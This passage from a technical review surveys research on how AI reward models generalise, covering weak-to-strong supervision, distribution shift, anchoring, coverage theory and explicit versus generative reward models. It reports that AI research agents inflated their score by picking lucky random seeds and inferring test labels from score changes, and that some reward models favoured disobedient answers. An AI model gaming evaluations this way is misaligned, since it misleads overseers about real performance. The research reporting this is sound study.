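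### Noise, small gaps and leaked answers

Preference labels contain many errors, but random errors in the test labels can't explain a low PGR. They lower the ceiling on measured accuracy, but they shrink every difference in accuracy by the same factor, so PGR doesn't change. With 20% of labels flipped, the accuracies of 60%, 61% and 70% in the earlier example become 56%, 56.6% and 62%, and PGR is still 0.6 / 6, or 10%.

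Habits that annotators share can reduce how much of the performance gap a student recovers. The ceiling model is trained on the annotators' own labels, so it can learn their conventions, such as a preference for answers that begin with a short summary. If the weak supervisor learns these conventions poorly, the student has to guess them, and a general understanding of good answers won't help much. Wen and colleagues tested an extreme case, using pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than chance, because what a pretrained model has learned about good poetry doesn't favour mentions of the sun. Any such conventions in the ChatGPT data would widen the gap that a student has to recover, but the dataset is private, so their number is unknown.

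#### When the two models are nearly equal

PGR also becomes unstable when the ceiling is only slightly above the supervisor. If the ceiling in the example were 62%, the student's one-point gain would give a PGR of 50%, and a one-point loss would give −50%.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained weakly supervised reward models on six public datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness, with two pairs of models, and tested them on held-out preference pairs from the same datasets. With ordinary training on weak labels, PGR ranged from −89% to about 1,000%. PGR divides by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, which their figures imply was never more than about 5.3 points and in one case was less than 0.1. Averages are more informative. The mean gain over the supervisor was about 1.2 points and the mean gap about 2.2, which gives a combined PGR of about 54%.

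That is far above the 10% that Burns and colleagues found, and similar to their results on language tasks. In five of the twelve runs, the student outperformed the model trained on human labels, possibly because the supervisor's predictions had averaged out some of the annotators' random errors. But the conditions were easier in other ways. The students had only about five to eight times as many parameters as their supervisors, and the Llama models had been trained as assistants, so they had already been exposed to preferences of this kind.

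A small gap would probably also make PGR vary widely, as it did for Le and colleagues, rather than keep it near 10% across many pairs of models. A small gap alone therefore does not convincingly explain the ChatGPT result.

#### Answers in the pretraining data

The comparison may favour the language tasks, because Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining text contained questions similar to those in some of their datasets, such as simple science questions. On seven language tasks, they found that showing the largest models five labelled examples often worked about as well as fine-tuning them. A weak supervisor only has to indicate the task to such a model, rather than teach it. The ChatGPT preference comparisons depend on the annotators' instructions and tastes, which are less likely to appear in public text.

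An experiment on images suggests that PGR can be high without leaked answers. AlexNet, an older image classifier, supervised simple classifiers built on networks that had learned from unlabelled images. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of images, the better student on 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels on 74.9%, so its PGR was 42%. A second student with a lower ceiling had a PGR of 58%. These students trained only a final linear layer, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with those for language models, but they are well above 10%.

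The chess results complicate any explanation based on values. The pretraining data included games by good players, and every puzzle has a best move that doesn't depend on taste. But PGR fell as the student models got larger, and some students with very weak supervisors played worse than they had before fine-tuning. So a capability with objective answers can also generalise poorly from weak labels. Burns and colleagues left open why the results for language tasks and preferences differed.

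### Attempts to close the gap in 2025 and 2026

If weak supervision does badly on preferences because weak labels fail to bring out what a model knows, better ways of bringing it out should help. In one test of this, Wen and colleagues applied the label-free method to Alpaca, where the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two answers. The test labels were the majority choice of four people. A model trained on its own labels did substantially better than one trained on human labels from a single annotator per pair. On mathematics and truthfulness, the method matched training on correct labels.

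They then trained a reward model for a version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 pairs without human labels, and used it to train an assistant. Another Anthropic reward model judged the assistant. On average, it scored about as well as an assistant trained with a reward model based on high-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and coding. The opposite pattern would be more likely if pretrained networks knew less about what people value than about technical subjects. However, an assistant could have scored higher by sharing the judging model's biases.

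Le and colleagues tried to preserve what the student already knew with ANCHOR, a method that adds a penalty when fine-tuning moves the student's hidden states far from those of the original pretrained model. On held-out pairs from the training datasets, students trained in the ordinary way scored an average of 1.01 points below the ceiling, while those trained with ANCHOR scored 0.11 points above it. PGR therefore need not be low for preferences, at least when the test pairs resemble the training pairs.

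*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) attributes poor weak-to-strong generalisation to errors in the weak model's answers. Its method has the weak model favour words that preference training made more likely, then trains the strong model on the resulting text. This raised win rates in chat comparisons by about 16.5% on average over the untrained models. Win rates measure the answers a policy writes, so they can't be compared directly with the 10% for reward models.

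#### A more even comparison

The most useful later comparison is in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. They used one pair of Qwen models, with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, on three yes-or-no tasks: predicting preferences between chat answers, checking solutions to mathematics problems and checking code. They also tried to prevent the models from solving these tasks by remembering pretraining data or using simple patterns in the labels.

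Most of the existing methods had a PGR of only about 20% across these tasks. PGR was no longer clearly lower for preferences than for capabilities, mainly because capabilities no longer had the high PGR found on the earlier language tasks. This suggests that much of the original difference came from the choice of language tasks. The evidence comes from only one pair of fairly small models, and the tests included some unfamiliar or harder examples, which could have lowered PGR by different amounts on each task.

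On the chat preferences, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 97% within five days. One of the agents' methods estimates how often the weak supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example, then combines the supervisor's labels with the strong model's predictions. Like the confidence loss, this allows the strong model's answers to differ from the supervisor's labels.

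The 97% figure is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some selected lucky random seeds or worked out test labels from changes in the score. Still, their best method also worked on the mathematics and coding tasks, so it did not depend entirely on the details of one preference dataset.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the agents' leading methods on Anthropic's own preference data, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the student. Accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the margin of error. When they asked the pretrained model to choose between two answers, its preferences were not strong enough to correct the weak labels. They suspect they asked in the wrong way, because they let it reply only "A" or "B", without reasoning first.

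## Reward models tested on unfamiliar preference data

The weak-supervision experiments mostly tested reward models on comparisons from the same source as the training data. A deployed system also receives requests unlike any its annotators judged, and the claim that learned utility functions generalise badly is mainly about those requests.

### Following instructions or recognising familiar text

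*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, by Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), is an early study of such cases. They built 69 tests, each pairing a training set with a test set of a different kind, and ran them mainly on LLaMA-30B, a language model Meta released that year. The reward model had to pick the answer that better followed the instruction, so guessing would score 50%.

Many of the tests changed the subject, difficulty or format of the questions, and the reward model often performed well. After training on Python problems, it chose the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time. Transfer from easy to hard problems was more moderate. For example, after training on easy Raven's matrices, a kind of pattern puzzle, the model scored 75% on much harder ones. The paper gives this figure once as accuracy and once as a share of the accuracy the model could reach. The two should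 be close, because the model could reach nearly 100% in most of the tests.

Other tests looked for particular mistakes. In one, the prompt tells the model not to do something but mentions that doing it would earn $100. The reward model often scored the disobedient answer higher.

| Training set | Test set | Accuracy | Accuracy after training on the test's own kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | US history | 84% | About 97% |
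| Mathematics | Instructions that mention a reward for disobeying | 46% | 92% |
| Python | Requests for a wrong answer | 42% | 95% |
| Pattern puzzles | Trick questions that people often get wrong | 13% | 100% |

In the last column, the same network did well once it had trained on similar examples, so a lack of ability did not cause these failures. Measuring how well a capability generalises would require testing a skill on data the network had not trained on, which the last column does not do.

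Clymer and colleagues concluded that the reward model had learned to recognise the kind of answer that a helpful, agreeable person on the internet might write, rather than to check whether an answer followed the instruction. In ordinary training data, that kind of answer usually follows the instruction too. A travel assistant's reward model could similarly learn to recognise what travel agents usually write instead of checking the traveller's request. It would still score sensible itineraries highly, and the mistake would appear only with an unusual request, such as a railway enthusiast asking for the slowest train to the coast.

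Clymer and colleagues' main evidence comes from a rule that needs no preference training, which is to choose the answer to which the original language model assigns a higher probability. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of test pairs but picked the correct answer on only 66%. It may not have learned the rule, though. If it had, its mistakes should have matched the rule's most closely when the rule worked well on the training set, but the correlation between how closely the mistakes matched and how well the rule worked was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning tends to pick out features common in pretraining text, but they call their evidence for this weak.

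Clymer and colleagues collected 15 of the hardest tests into a benchmark and tried seven techniques on it. The best technique searched for a direction in the network's internal activations that separated good answers from bad ones, without changing the network's weights. On a scale where the probable-text rule scores 0 and a model trained on each test's own kind of data scores 48, this technique scored 12 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 4. It was still close to random or worse on 6 of the 15 tests. That failure rate is not typical, because the tests were chosen for how badly ordinary fine-tuning did on them.

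Larger models did better when the subject, difficulty or format changed, but on average they did no better on the tests for particular mistakes. Their errors also matched those of the probable-text rule more often. The models had only 3 to 30 billion parameters and were far weaker than current ones, so newer evidence is needed on whether size helps.

### Size and stated preferences

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether the scores of 24 reward-model set-ups, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, adapt to what a user asks for. Each of the 1,097 items has four answers to the same question in different styles. For each answer, a language model wrote a request that the answer fits best, then paraphrased it twice. In an item about armed robbery, a terse legal definition is best for somebody drafting court documents, and a long, chatty explanation is best for somebody preparing a safety workshop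 for teenagers. A reward model that always scores the same style highest will fail most of these requests.

The best scalar reward model, with 8 billion parameters, chose the right answer in 69.97% of pairs. Zhou and Li prompted a general language model with 235 billion parameters to rank the four answers, and it got 69.77% of pairs right. Both models picked the best of the four about 49% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The reward model was much more consistent, putting the answers in the same order for all three phrasings of a request 58% of the time, compared with 16% for the language model.

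Size still makes a difference. When Zhou and Li prompted an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to rank the answers, it got only 57.84% of pairs right, about 12 points less than the larger Qwen3 model prompted the same way. The small reward model, which is also from the Qwen3 family, made up that difference through training. It comes from the project in which Liu and colleagues curated 26 million comparisons. On this test, training on a large amount of preference data raised accuracy about as much as a 29-fold increase in parameters.

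Accuracy also depends heavily on how researchers extract a judgement. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy ranged from 45% to 67% across methods, so a low score may be weak evidence of what a network has learned.

Language models wrote the requests and answers and did most of the checking, so it is hard to say how well a person would do. The preferences also concern only style. For mathematics and code, Zhou and Li kept only correct answers, so a model's score reflects how well it judges style, not its ability in either subject. They did not test a capability under a comparable change.

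### From one preference dataset to another

In RMGAP, the request indicates what the user wants, but annotators' standards usually go unstated and differ between datasets. A reward model that has learned one group's standard may therefore do badly on another's. Le and colleagues measured this with the same weakly supervised reward models that had done well on familiar pairs. Three of the datasets are about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Each supervisor and student was trained on one dataset, then tested on the other two in the same category without further training.

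Le and colleagues measured transfer in two ways. The absolute gain is the student's accuracy on the new dataset minus its supervisor's. The net transfer score is that gain minus any shortfall in the student's accuracy relative to its supervisor's on the original dataset. One Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with labels its supervisor chose using reasons written by the larger model. It beat the supervisor by 8.2 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data but fell 11.6 points behind on HelpSteer3, so its net score was −3.4.

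The next table shows how two students' results change from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic's helpfulness data. "Anchoring" refers to the ANCHOR method, which keeps a student close to its pretrained state.

| Accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Small supervisor | 53.0% | 59.4% |
| Student with ordinary training | 54.4% | 59.4% |
| Student with anchoring | 61.2% | 56.8% |
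| Large model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels | 61.0% | 58.4% |
| Large model trained on Anthropic's own labels | 72.6% | 71.3% |

Anchoring worked well for Llama. The ordinary student barely beat its supervisor, while the anchored one did as well as a model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels. For Qwen, anchoring reduced performance on the new dataset, even though the anchored student had slightly outperformed its supervisor on HelpSteer3. Le and colleagues changed the strength of the penalty and the layer it applied to, but this didn't fix the problem.

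Even the successful student was more than 11 points behind a model trained on Anthropic's own labels. Across all 24 transfers, students with ordinary training averaged 6.4 points behind a model trained on the target dataset's own labels. Models trained on the first dataset's original labels were 5.2 points behind, so most of the shortfall comes from changing datasets and only about 1.2 points from weak supervision. Anchoring reduced the part due to weak supervision to 0.2 points.

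That 5.2-point loss overstates how badly preferences generalise, because a model trained on the target dataset can also learn its annotators' habits. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data. People labelled both datasets, but GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, the third helpfulness dataset. Even a person with an excellent general sense of what is helpful would lose points when moving between such standards. Le and colleagues changed the prompts, answer style and annotators together, so their results can't separate these causes. They also didn't test whether performance on a skill would drop as much after a similar change.

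### How fine-tuning can damage what a network knows

The anchoring penalty contains no information about what people prefer, and the anchored Llama student learned from the same labels as the ordinary one. So if limiting how far the network moves improves its judgement of unfamiliar pairs, ordinary fine-tuning was probably damaging something useful the network had learned in pretraining.

Le and colleagues checked this by freezing the networks of the trained Llama students and fitting a new linear layer to each, using HelpSteer3's original labels. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the layer was right 60.0% of the time with the anchored network and 55.1% with the ordinary one. The anchored network also did 4.1 points better on HelpSteer3. Information about preferences was therefore easier to read out of the anchored network, even for people whose judgements were not in its training data.

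Simpler ways of limiting fine-tuning also helped, though less consistently. On Anthropic's data, the Llama student's gain over its supervisor rose from 1.5 points to 3.8 with early stopping, 4.2 with a penalty on weight changes, and 8.2 with anchoring. On UltraFeedback, however, the weight penalty did better than anchoring. The weakest of the three anchoring penalties worked best, so the network still has to change to some extent.

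These results support the view that pretraining supplies much of what a reward model needs and that fine-tuning mainly has to select from it. They also show that training on a narrow dataset can degrade the concepts it is supposed to select, a risk the pointer argument leaves out. Researchers have found that fine-tuning harms transfer in other kinds of network too, so this damage is not evidence that values are especially fragile.

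It doesn't explain the Qwen failure, though. Even when the large Qwen model was trained on HelpSteer3's original labels, it was less accurate on Anthropic's data than the small supervisor. The problem seems to be that what this model learns from HelpSteer3 transfers poorly to Anthropic's data.

### Coverage and margins

A reward model can also fail on new pairs because its training comparisons never determined which answer is better. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that how well a reward model learns from comparisons depends on whether they link the answers in the test and whether the true scores of those answers are far enough apart.

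Suppose the stranded family can take a night bus, a morning flight, a hire car or a train. Annotators compare the bus with the flight and the car with the train, but never compare options across the two pairs.

| | Bus | Flight | Car | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other scores that fit equally well | 3 | 2 | 11 | 10 |

The gaps within each compared pair are the same in both rows, so both rows give the same probabilities for every training comparison. But they imply opposite answers about whether the family should fly or drive. More comparisons of the same two kinds would not settle this, but comparing the flight with the car would. The annotators' choices would then show that the flight is 1 point better than the car, and adding the three gaps would show that the bus is 3 points better than the train.

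The size of each gap, called the margin, matters because the reward model estimates it from a limited number of choices. If the estimate can be off by up to 0.4, a true gap of 1 will come out between 0.6 and 1.4, and the reward model will rank the two options correctly. A true gap of 0.3 could come out between −0.1 and 0.7, so the model might reverse the order.

Pukdee and colleagues combine the two conditions in one bound. If the network can represent the true scores, then with high probability, for any threshold k,

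accuracy ≥ P(|gap| ≥ k) − C / (k²·λ).

The first term is the share of test pairs whose true scores differ by at least k. C shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. λ measures connectivity and is small when two scoring functions can nearly agree on all the training comparisons but disagree widely about the test answers. When annotators compare only the two separate pairs, λ is zero for a model that stores one score per option, so the bound gives no guarantee. Linking the four options in a chain makes λ positive. Spreading the same number of comparisons over all six possible pairs makes λ about 3.4 times as large as in the chain, because fewer conclusions depend on adding up several uncertain score differences.

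A neural network doesn't need to see every pair of options compared. If it has learned from other travellers how people weigh a sleepless night against a long drive, it can use those features to predict a preference between options it hasn't seen compared. But the training data must contain pairs in which the relevant features differ.

The GENIES failures fit this account because ordinary training pairs rarely show whether an answer won because it followed the instruction or because it read like familiar text. In some tests, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with examples of the kind used in the test greatly improved accuracy. Six examples could hardly have taught the network a new ability, but they could have shown it which of two familiar features to use. But a model that had learned to favour short answers continued to do so even when a tenth of its examples showed the opposite.

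Pukdee and colleagues also measured both quantities on real data. For each of four datasets, they trained a linear layer on top of a frozen Llama model with 10,000 pairs, then tested it on UltraFeedback pairs, using a strong reward model's choices as the correct answers.

| Training data | Connectivity to the test (× 10⁻⁴) | Average margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
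| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity gave the lowest accuracy despite large margins, and UltraFeedback, which had a large margin and fairly high connectivity, did best. This pattern is suggestive at most, because there were only four datasets and PKU-SafeRLHF did no worse than HH-RLHF even though its connectivity was much lower. In experiments with artificial data, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but it was not always good when connectivity was high.

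The theory assumes that the training and test data share one set of true scores. When two groups of annotators want different things, comparing more options will not reconcile them, so the theory does not cover part of the loss that Le and colleagues measured. The theory also applies to any scoring function that a network learns from comparisons, whether the scores measure kindness or the speed of a program. Pukdee and colleagues did not test a skill, but their results give no reason to think that poor coverage harms values more than skills.

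### Capabilities under similar changes

In the closest thing to a matched test, Huang and colleagues rewrote competition mathematics problems with new scenarios or misleading additions (described in Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*). The changes hurt both the language models that solved the problems and the reward models that checked solutions step by step. Average performance across all the models fell by 24.9% on one set of problems and 11.8% on another, but these combined figures don't show whether solving or judging suffered more. The reward models were judging correctness, so the experiment leaves open how well judgements of taste would hold up.

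A learned judge can transfer badly even when its target is objective. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether an AI agent will complete its task from the record of the agent's actions. Its accuracy measure is the probability that it scores a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. For agents built on a language model missing from the training data, the predictor scored about 0.80 after training on one other language model and 0.84 after training on two, close to the 0.86 it achieved for language models it had trained on. But on unfamiliar benchmarks, it did no better than a version without this training, and sometimes worse. Some reward models had similar trouble when they moved to a new preference dataset.

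Reward models can also transfer well from easy mathematics problems to harder ones. The same survey describes work by Sun and colleagues, who trained reward models on easy problems. Using these models to weight votes among several answers improved performance on harder problems by 8–10% over simple majority voting. A policy trained against such a reward model reached 34.0% accuracy, compared with 31.4% for a policy trained to imitate solutions from the full dataset. This fits Millidge's view that judging can generalise further than acting, but the two policies also differed in their training method, which could account for the 2.6-point gap.

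Distance from the training subject also matters. According to the survey, a reward model trained on mathematics remained useful in physics and chemistry but did much worse in psychology and history. How a model reaches its estimate may matter too. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), a model that forecasts success by reasoning in words had less than half the error of a scalar model on unfamiliar competition problems, but only a modest advantage on familiar ones.

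## Scalar, implicit and generative reward models

Two reward models that start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons can still judge unfamiliar answers very differently if they produce their scores in different ways. Comparing such models directly tests Millidge's view that we can infer equal generalisation from a shared kind of network. If he were right, changing only how the network produces its score should make little difference.

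### Three ways to get a score

An explicit reward model is the scalar kind, with a linear layer on top of the network. Its score for an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y),

where h(x, y) is the hidden state after the network has processed the prompt and the whole answer, and u is a list of learned weights. The model multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results.

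An implicit reward model has no extra layer. Its score depends on how much training has changed the probability that the language model would write the answer itself:

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model now gives to the whole answer, π_ref(y | x) is the probability it gave before training, and β is a fixed scaling factor. Suppose training doubled the probability of the night-bus itinerary and halved that of the morning-flight itinerary. If β is 0.1, the scores are about 0.07 and −0.07, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 53% probability that a person chooses the bus. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way to train assistants, puts these scores into the usual loss for comparisons, so it trains the policy without a separate reward model. The finished policy can also serve as a reward model.

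A generative reward model gives its judgement in words. It usually reads two answers, may write out some reasoning, and then names the better one. In a simpler version, the prompt contains one answer and a question about whether it is correct, and the score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes".

### What happens when the wording changes

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) compares explicit and implicit reward models built from the same six language models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters. Both kinds were trained on the same comparisons with the same loss, and after training both ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly. Any difference in accuracy on new pairs is therefore a difference in generalisation.

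They trained one set of models on 2,000 comparisons of chat answers from UltraFeedback and another on 1,000 comparisons of solutions to mathematics problems. To change the wording of the chat test without changing its meaning, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the answers or translate them into French and Spanish. In a manual check of 40 paraphrases, one had lost the original meaning.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
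|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same pairs, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | The same pairs in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | Code (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Code (RewardBench) | 60.4% | 74.0% |

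The explicit model did better on the paraphrased answers in every matched pair. But among models trained on chat, the implicit ones did better on mathematics and code, averaging 72.0% across two mathematics tests and one code test, compared with 62.1% for the explicit ones. Much of that lead comes from the RewardBench mathematics pairs, since the two kinds of model tied at about 59% on the other mathematics test.

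The most striking results are on the RewardBench mathematics pairs. After training on chat, the explicit models scored close to chance and the implicit ones were right about three-quarters of the time. After training on other mathematics problems, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones scored close to chance. Razin and colleagues explain the second result but do not explain the first. The 98.8% is higher than the explicit models' score on new pairs from their own training source. Models this small are unlikely to have learned to check mathematics so well from 1,000 examples, so the two datasets may share some simpler difference between right and wrong solutions.

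### Why implicit models depend on particular words

To explain the effect of wording, Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on one comparison changes the score of some other answer. They assumed that training leaves the hidden states fixed and adjusts only the last layer. For an explicit model, the change is

Δr = η·g·h(new) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)].

Here η is the size of the training step, and g is the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong choice. The new answer's score rises if its hidden state aligns more closely with the chosen answer's than with the rejected answer's. Hidden states capture much of a text's meaning, so training on one answer can raise the score of a paraphrase that shares no words with it.

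The formula for an implicit model compares the new answer with each training answer token by token. Each pair of tokens has a coefficient,

c = s − p − q + o.

Here s is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 if they differ, p is the probability of the new token in the training token's place, and q is the probability of the training token in the new token's place. The last term, o, measures how much the model's predictions for the two places overlap.

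Suppose the chosen answer contains "yes", and the model gives "yes" and "certainly" a probability of 40% each in both places, with the rest spread thinly over other words. The overlap is about 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.32. If the new answer also contains "yes", the coefficient is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.32, or 0.52. If it contains "certainly", the coefficient is −0.48. When the hidden states at the two places are similar, a positive coefficient raises the new answer's score and a negative one lowers it. Training on an answer can therefore lower the score of another answer with the same meaning, especially if its words are natural substitutes for the original ones.

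The simplest case is a one-word answer. The last layer of a language model has separate weights for each token, so training the model to prefer "yes" to "no" adjusts only the weights for those two tokens and teaches it nothing about whether "certainly" is better than "nope". Razin and colleagues proved that in this case an implicit model's accuracy on unseen words stays at exactly 50%, however long it trains. An explicit model can rank unseen words correctly if their hidden states are arranged by meaning.

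They tested the prediction with longer answers and without freezing the hidden states. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. In the training data, the preferred answer always agreed, using one of four wordings, and the rejected answer disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models were both perfect on these wordings, even with new statements. When the answers were worded differently, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

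At 2% accuracy, the implicit models almost always preferred the disagreement. The wording may have exaggerated the effect. Two of the four rejected answers in training began with "My judgement", and both of the new agreements began with "My response". A model that had learned to make "My" less likely as a first word would score those agreements lower. This fits the theory, but different paraphrases might have brought accuracy closer to 50%.

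Razin and colleagues also tested the generative version that uses the probability of "Yes". It scored 71.4% on new chat pairs and averaged 66.6% on the paraphrased and translated ones, much like the explicit models. This version has the same last layer as an implicit model, with a set of weights for every token, but it produces its score after processing the whole answer. The implicit models' weakness therefore seems to come from basing the score on the probabilities of the answer's own words. Removing π_ref from the implicit formula did not help, and explicit models that averaged the hidden states at every position in the answer did not have the same weakness.

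All of these models learned from at most 2,000 comparisons. Millions of comparisons would cover many more wordings and might shrink the gap, but these experiments did not vary the amount of data.

### Is generating harder than judging?

Other researchers had suggested a different reason for the poor results of implicit models. Raising an answer's score also makes the model more likely to write that answer, so an implicit model might have to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. If producing them is harder, the model might score answers less accurately.

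Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start along the given connections. Checking a proposed route is easy, but there is no known fast method that always finds one. The researchers trained models with a billion parameters on 1,000 networks of ten points each, where the chosen answer was a valid route and the rejected one was not. On new networks, the implicit models picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit ones 98.0%. The implicit models wrote no valid routes when the researchers had them generate their own.

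This is possible because the implicit score depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, and a tiny probability can grow many times over and still be tiny. If β is 0.01 and every valid route must score at least 0.01 more than every invalid one, the total probability of valid routes never has to grow by more than a factor of e (about 2.7). A model that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a valid route could judge routes perfectly while its chance of writing one stayed below three in a billion.

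This result shows that the need to generate does not explain the gap in general. It is also a clear example of Millidge's view that judging is easier than acting, since the network learned to judge solutions it could not produce. But a precise rule determines whether a route is valid, as it does for a proof, so the experiment provides little evidence about judging whether a tired family would be glad they took the bus.

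### Reasoning before judging

Explicit and implicit models produce a score without writing anything first. A generative model can use some of the abilities that help language models with other tasks, such as working through a problem in steps. If those abilities improve with model size, its judgement might too.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained Qwen2.5 models to judge in this way. The model first decides whether a request is mainly a reasoning problem or a chat. For a reasoning problem, it works out its own solution and compares the two answers with it. For a chat, it writes a list of weighted criteria and applies them. Training began with about 8,700 such judgements written by stronger models. It continued with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for choosing the answer labelled as preferred and −1 for choosing the other.

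Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 73.9% with 7 billion parameters, 77.8% with 14 billion and 81.2% with 32 billion. The improvement over the same model before training also grew with size. Chen and colleagues contrasted this with two families of scalar models in which the larger version did worse. One of them, InternLM2, scored 73.9% with 7 billion parameters and 73.6% with 20 billion.

This is weak evidence that reasoning makes a reward model gain more from size. The trend rests on only three sizes, and each trained model is compared with its untrained version rather than with a scalar model trained on the same data. In the second scalar family, the smaller model was built on Llama and the larger one on Gemma, so size was not the only difference. Liu and colleagues found that scalar models do improve with size when compared within the Qwen family and within the Llama family.

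Chen and colleagues tested reasoning against direct answers on the same comparisons, using models with 32 billion parameters. The model that reasoned first scored 81.2%, while one that learned to name the better answer immediately scored 77.4%. With only about 9,000 training examples, the scores were 79.2% and 76.6%. Reasoning seems to help, although part of the gain may come from the stronger models' written judgements, which contain more information than a label. Testing a single size can't show whether the advantage grows with model size.

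The gains were largest where the model could work out the right answer. On RM-Bench, the benchmark that requires the most reasoning, the best earlier models had scored 73% in mathematics and 63% in code. A 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, built on a model that already had extensive training in reasoning, scored 91.8% and 74.1%. At all three sizes, starting from such a model raised the overall RM-Bench score but lowered the overall score on RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. At 32 billion parameters, the RM-Bench score rose from 79.1% to 83.9% and the RMB score fell from 73.0% to 69.8%. WorldPM had shown a similar split, with larger gains in judging correctness than in agreeing with people's tastes.

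#### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) found that generative reward models often gave a poor argument for a correct verdict. It compared the models' written judgements with critiques that people had written of the same answers. In strong models, about 20% to 30% of correct verdicts rested on a flawed critique, such as one that complained about a minor point and missed the main problem. For a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, the share was 44%. Another language model made the comparisons, and it may have marked down some sound critiques that made a different point from the human one.

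On mathematics problems, the same models almost never reached the right answer through invalid reasoning, because there are many possible answers and a bad argument rarely leads to the correct one. In a comparison, a model that guesses between the two options earns the full reward half the time. Comparisons therefore give a noisier training signal than mathematics problems, even with the same network and training method. Adding a reward for making the same main points as the human critique improved accuracy, which suggests that some of the shortfall in judging preferences comes from how little information a two-way label contains.

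#### Better judges, weaker teachers

Developers mostly want reward models for training policies, where the advantage of generative models is less clear. *RRC* (2026) reports that generative models ranked answers much better than scalar models trained on the same preference data, but improved results only marginally when their outputs served as scores in reinforcement learning. The usual score is the probability the model gives to its verdict, which often becomes unreliable when the model reasons first. After arguing for one answer, a model may choose it with near certainty whether it is slightly better or far better.

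Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They first trained a model with 32 billion parameters to predict Reddit users' votes on short stories, and used it as the gold standard. They then trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on its labels. Some judges gave a verdict immediately and others reasoned first. Finally, they used the judges to train policies that wrote stories.

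The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately produced the better policy, according to the gold standard. One reasoning judge also trained a better policy when its accuracy was 79.2% than after more training had raised it to 82.3%.

Reasoning judges also didn't gain more from size than judges that answered immediately. Raychev and colleagues rated the policies on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. In their fitted formula, doubling the size of the judge raised the policy's rating by 136 points if the judge answered immediately and by 116 if it reasoned first. Policies trained with the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a peak rating of 1,507, slightly higher than the 1,451 reached with the 14-billion-parameter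 one.

These results don't establish that reasoning makes a judge worse at training policies. The reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning and the others by imitating labels, so the training method could explain the difference. The gold standard also answered immediately and came from the same model family, so it may have favoured judges like itself. When another language model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred the story from the policy trained by an immediate judge in 42 pairs, barely more than half. Still, the results show that RM-R1's larger accuracy gains at larger sizes need not lead to larger gains in the policies a judge trains.

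### Why a single score saves data

Explicit and implicit reward models give each answer its own score. A judge that reads two answers together and picks the better one doesn't have to score them individually, so it can represent a wider range of preferences. This flexibility has a statistical drawback, which *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) illustrates with a simple example.

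Suppose there are K answers to one prompt, and n people compare each possible pair. In the example, the probability that a person prefers answer i to answer j is

P(i over j) = 1/2 + r_i − r_j,

where r_i and r_j are the answers' scores. This is a simpler rule than the logistic formula in the Bradley–Terry model, but it also assumes one score per answer. The scores add up to zero.

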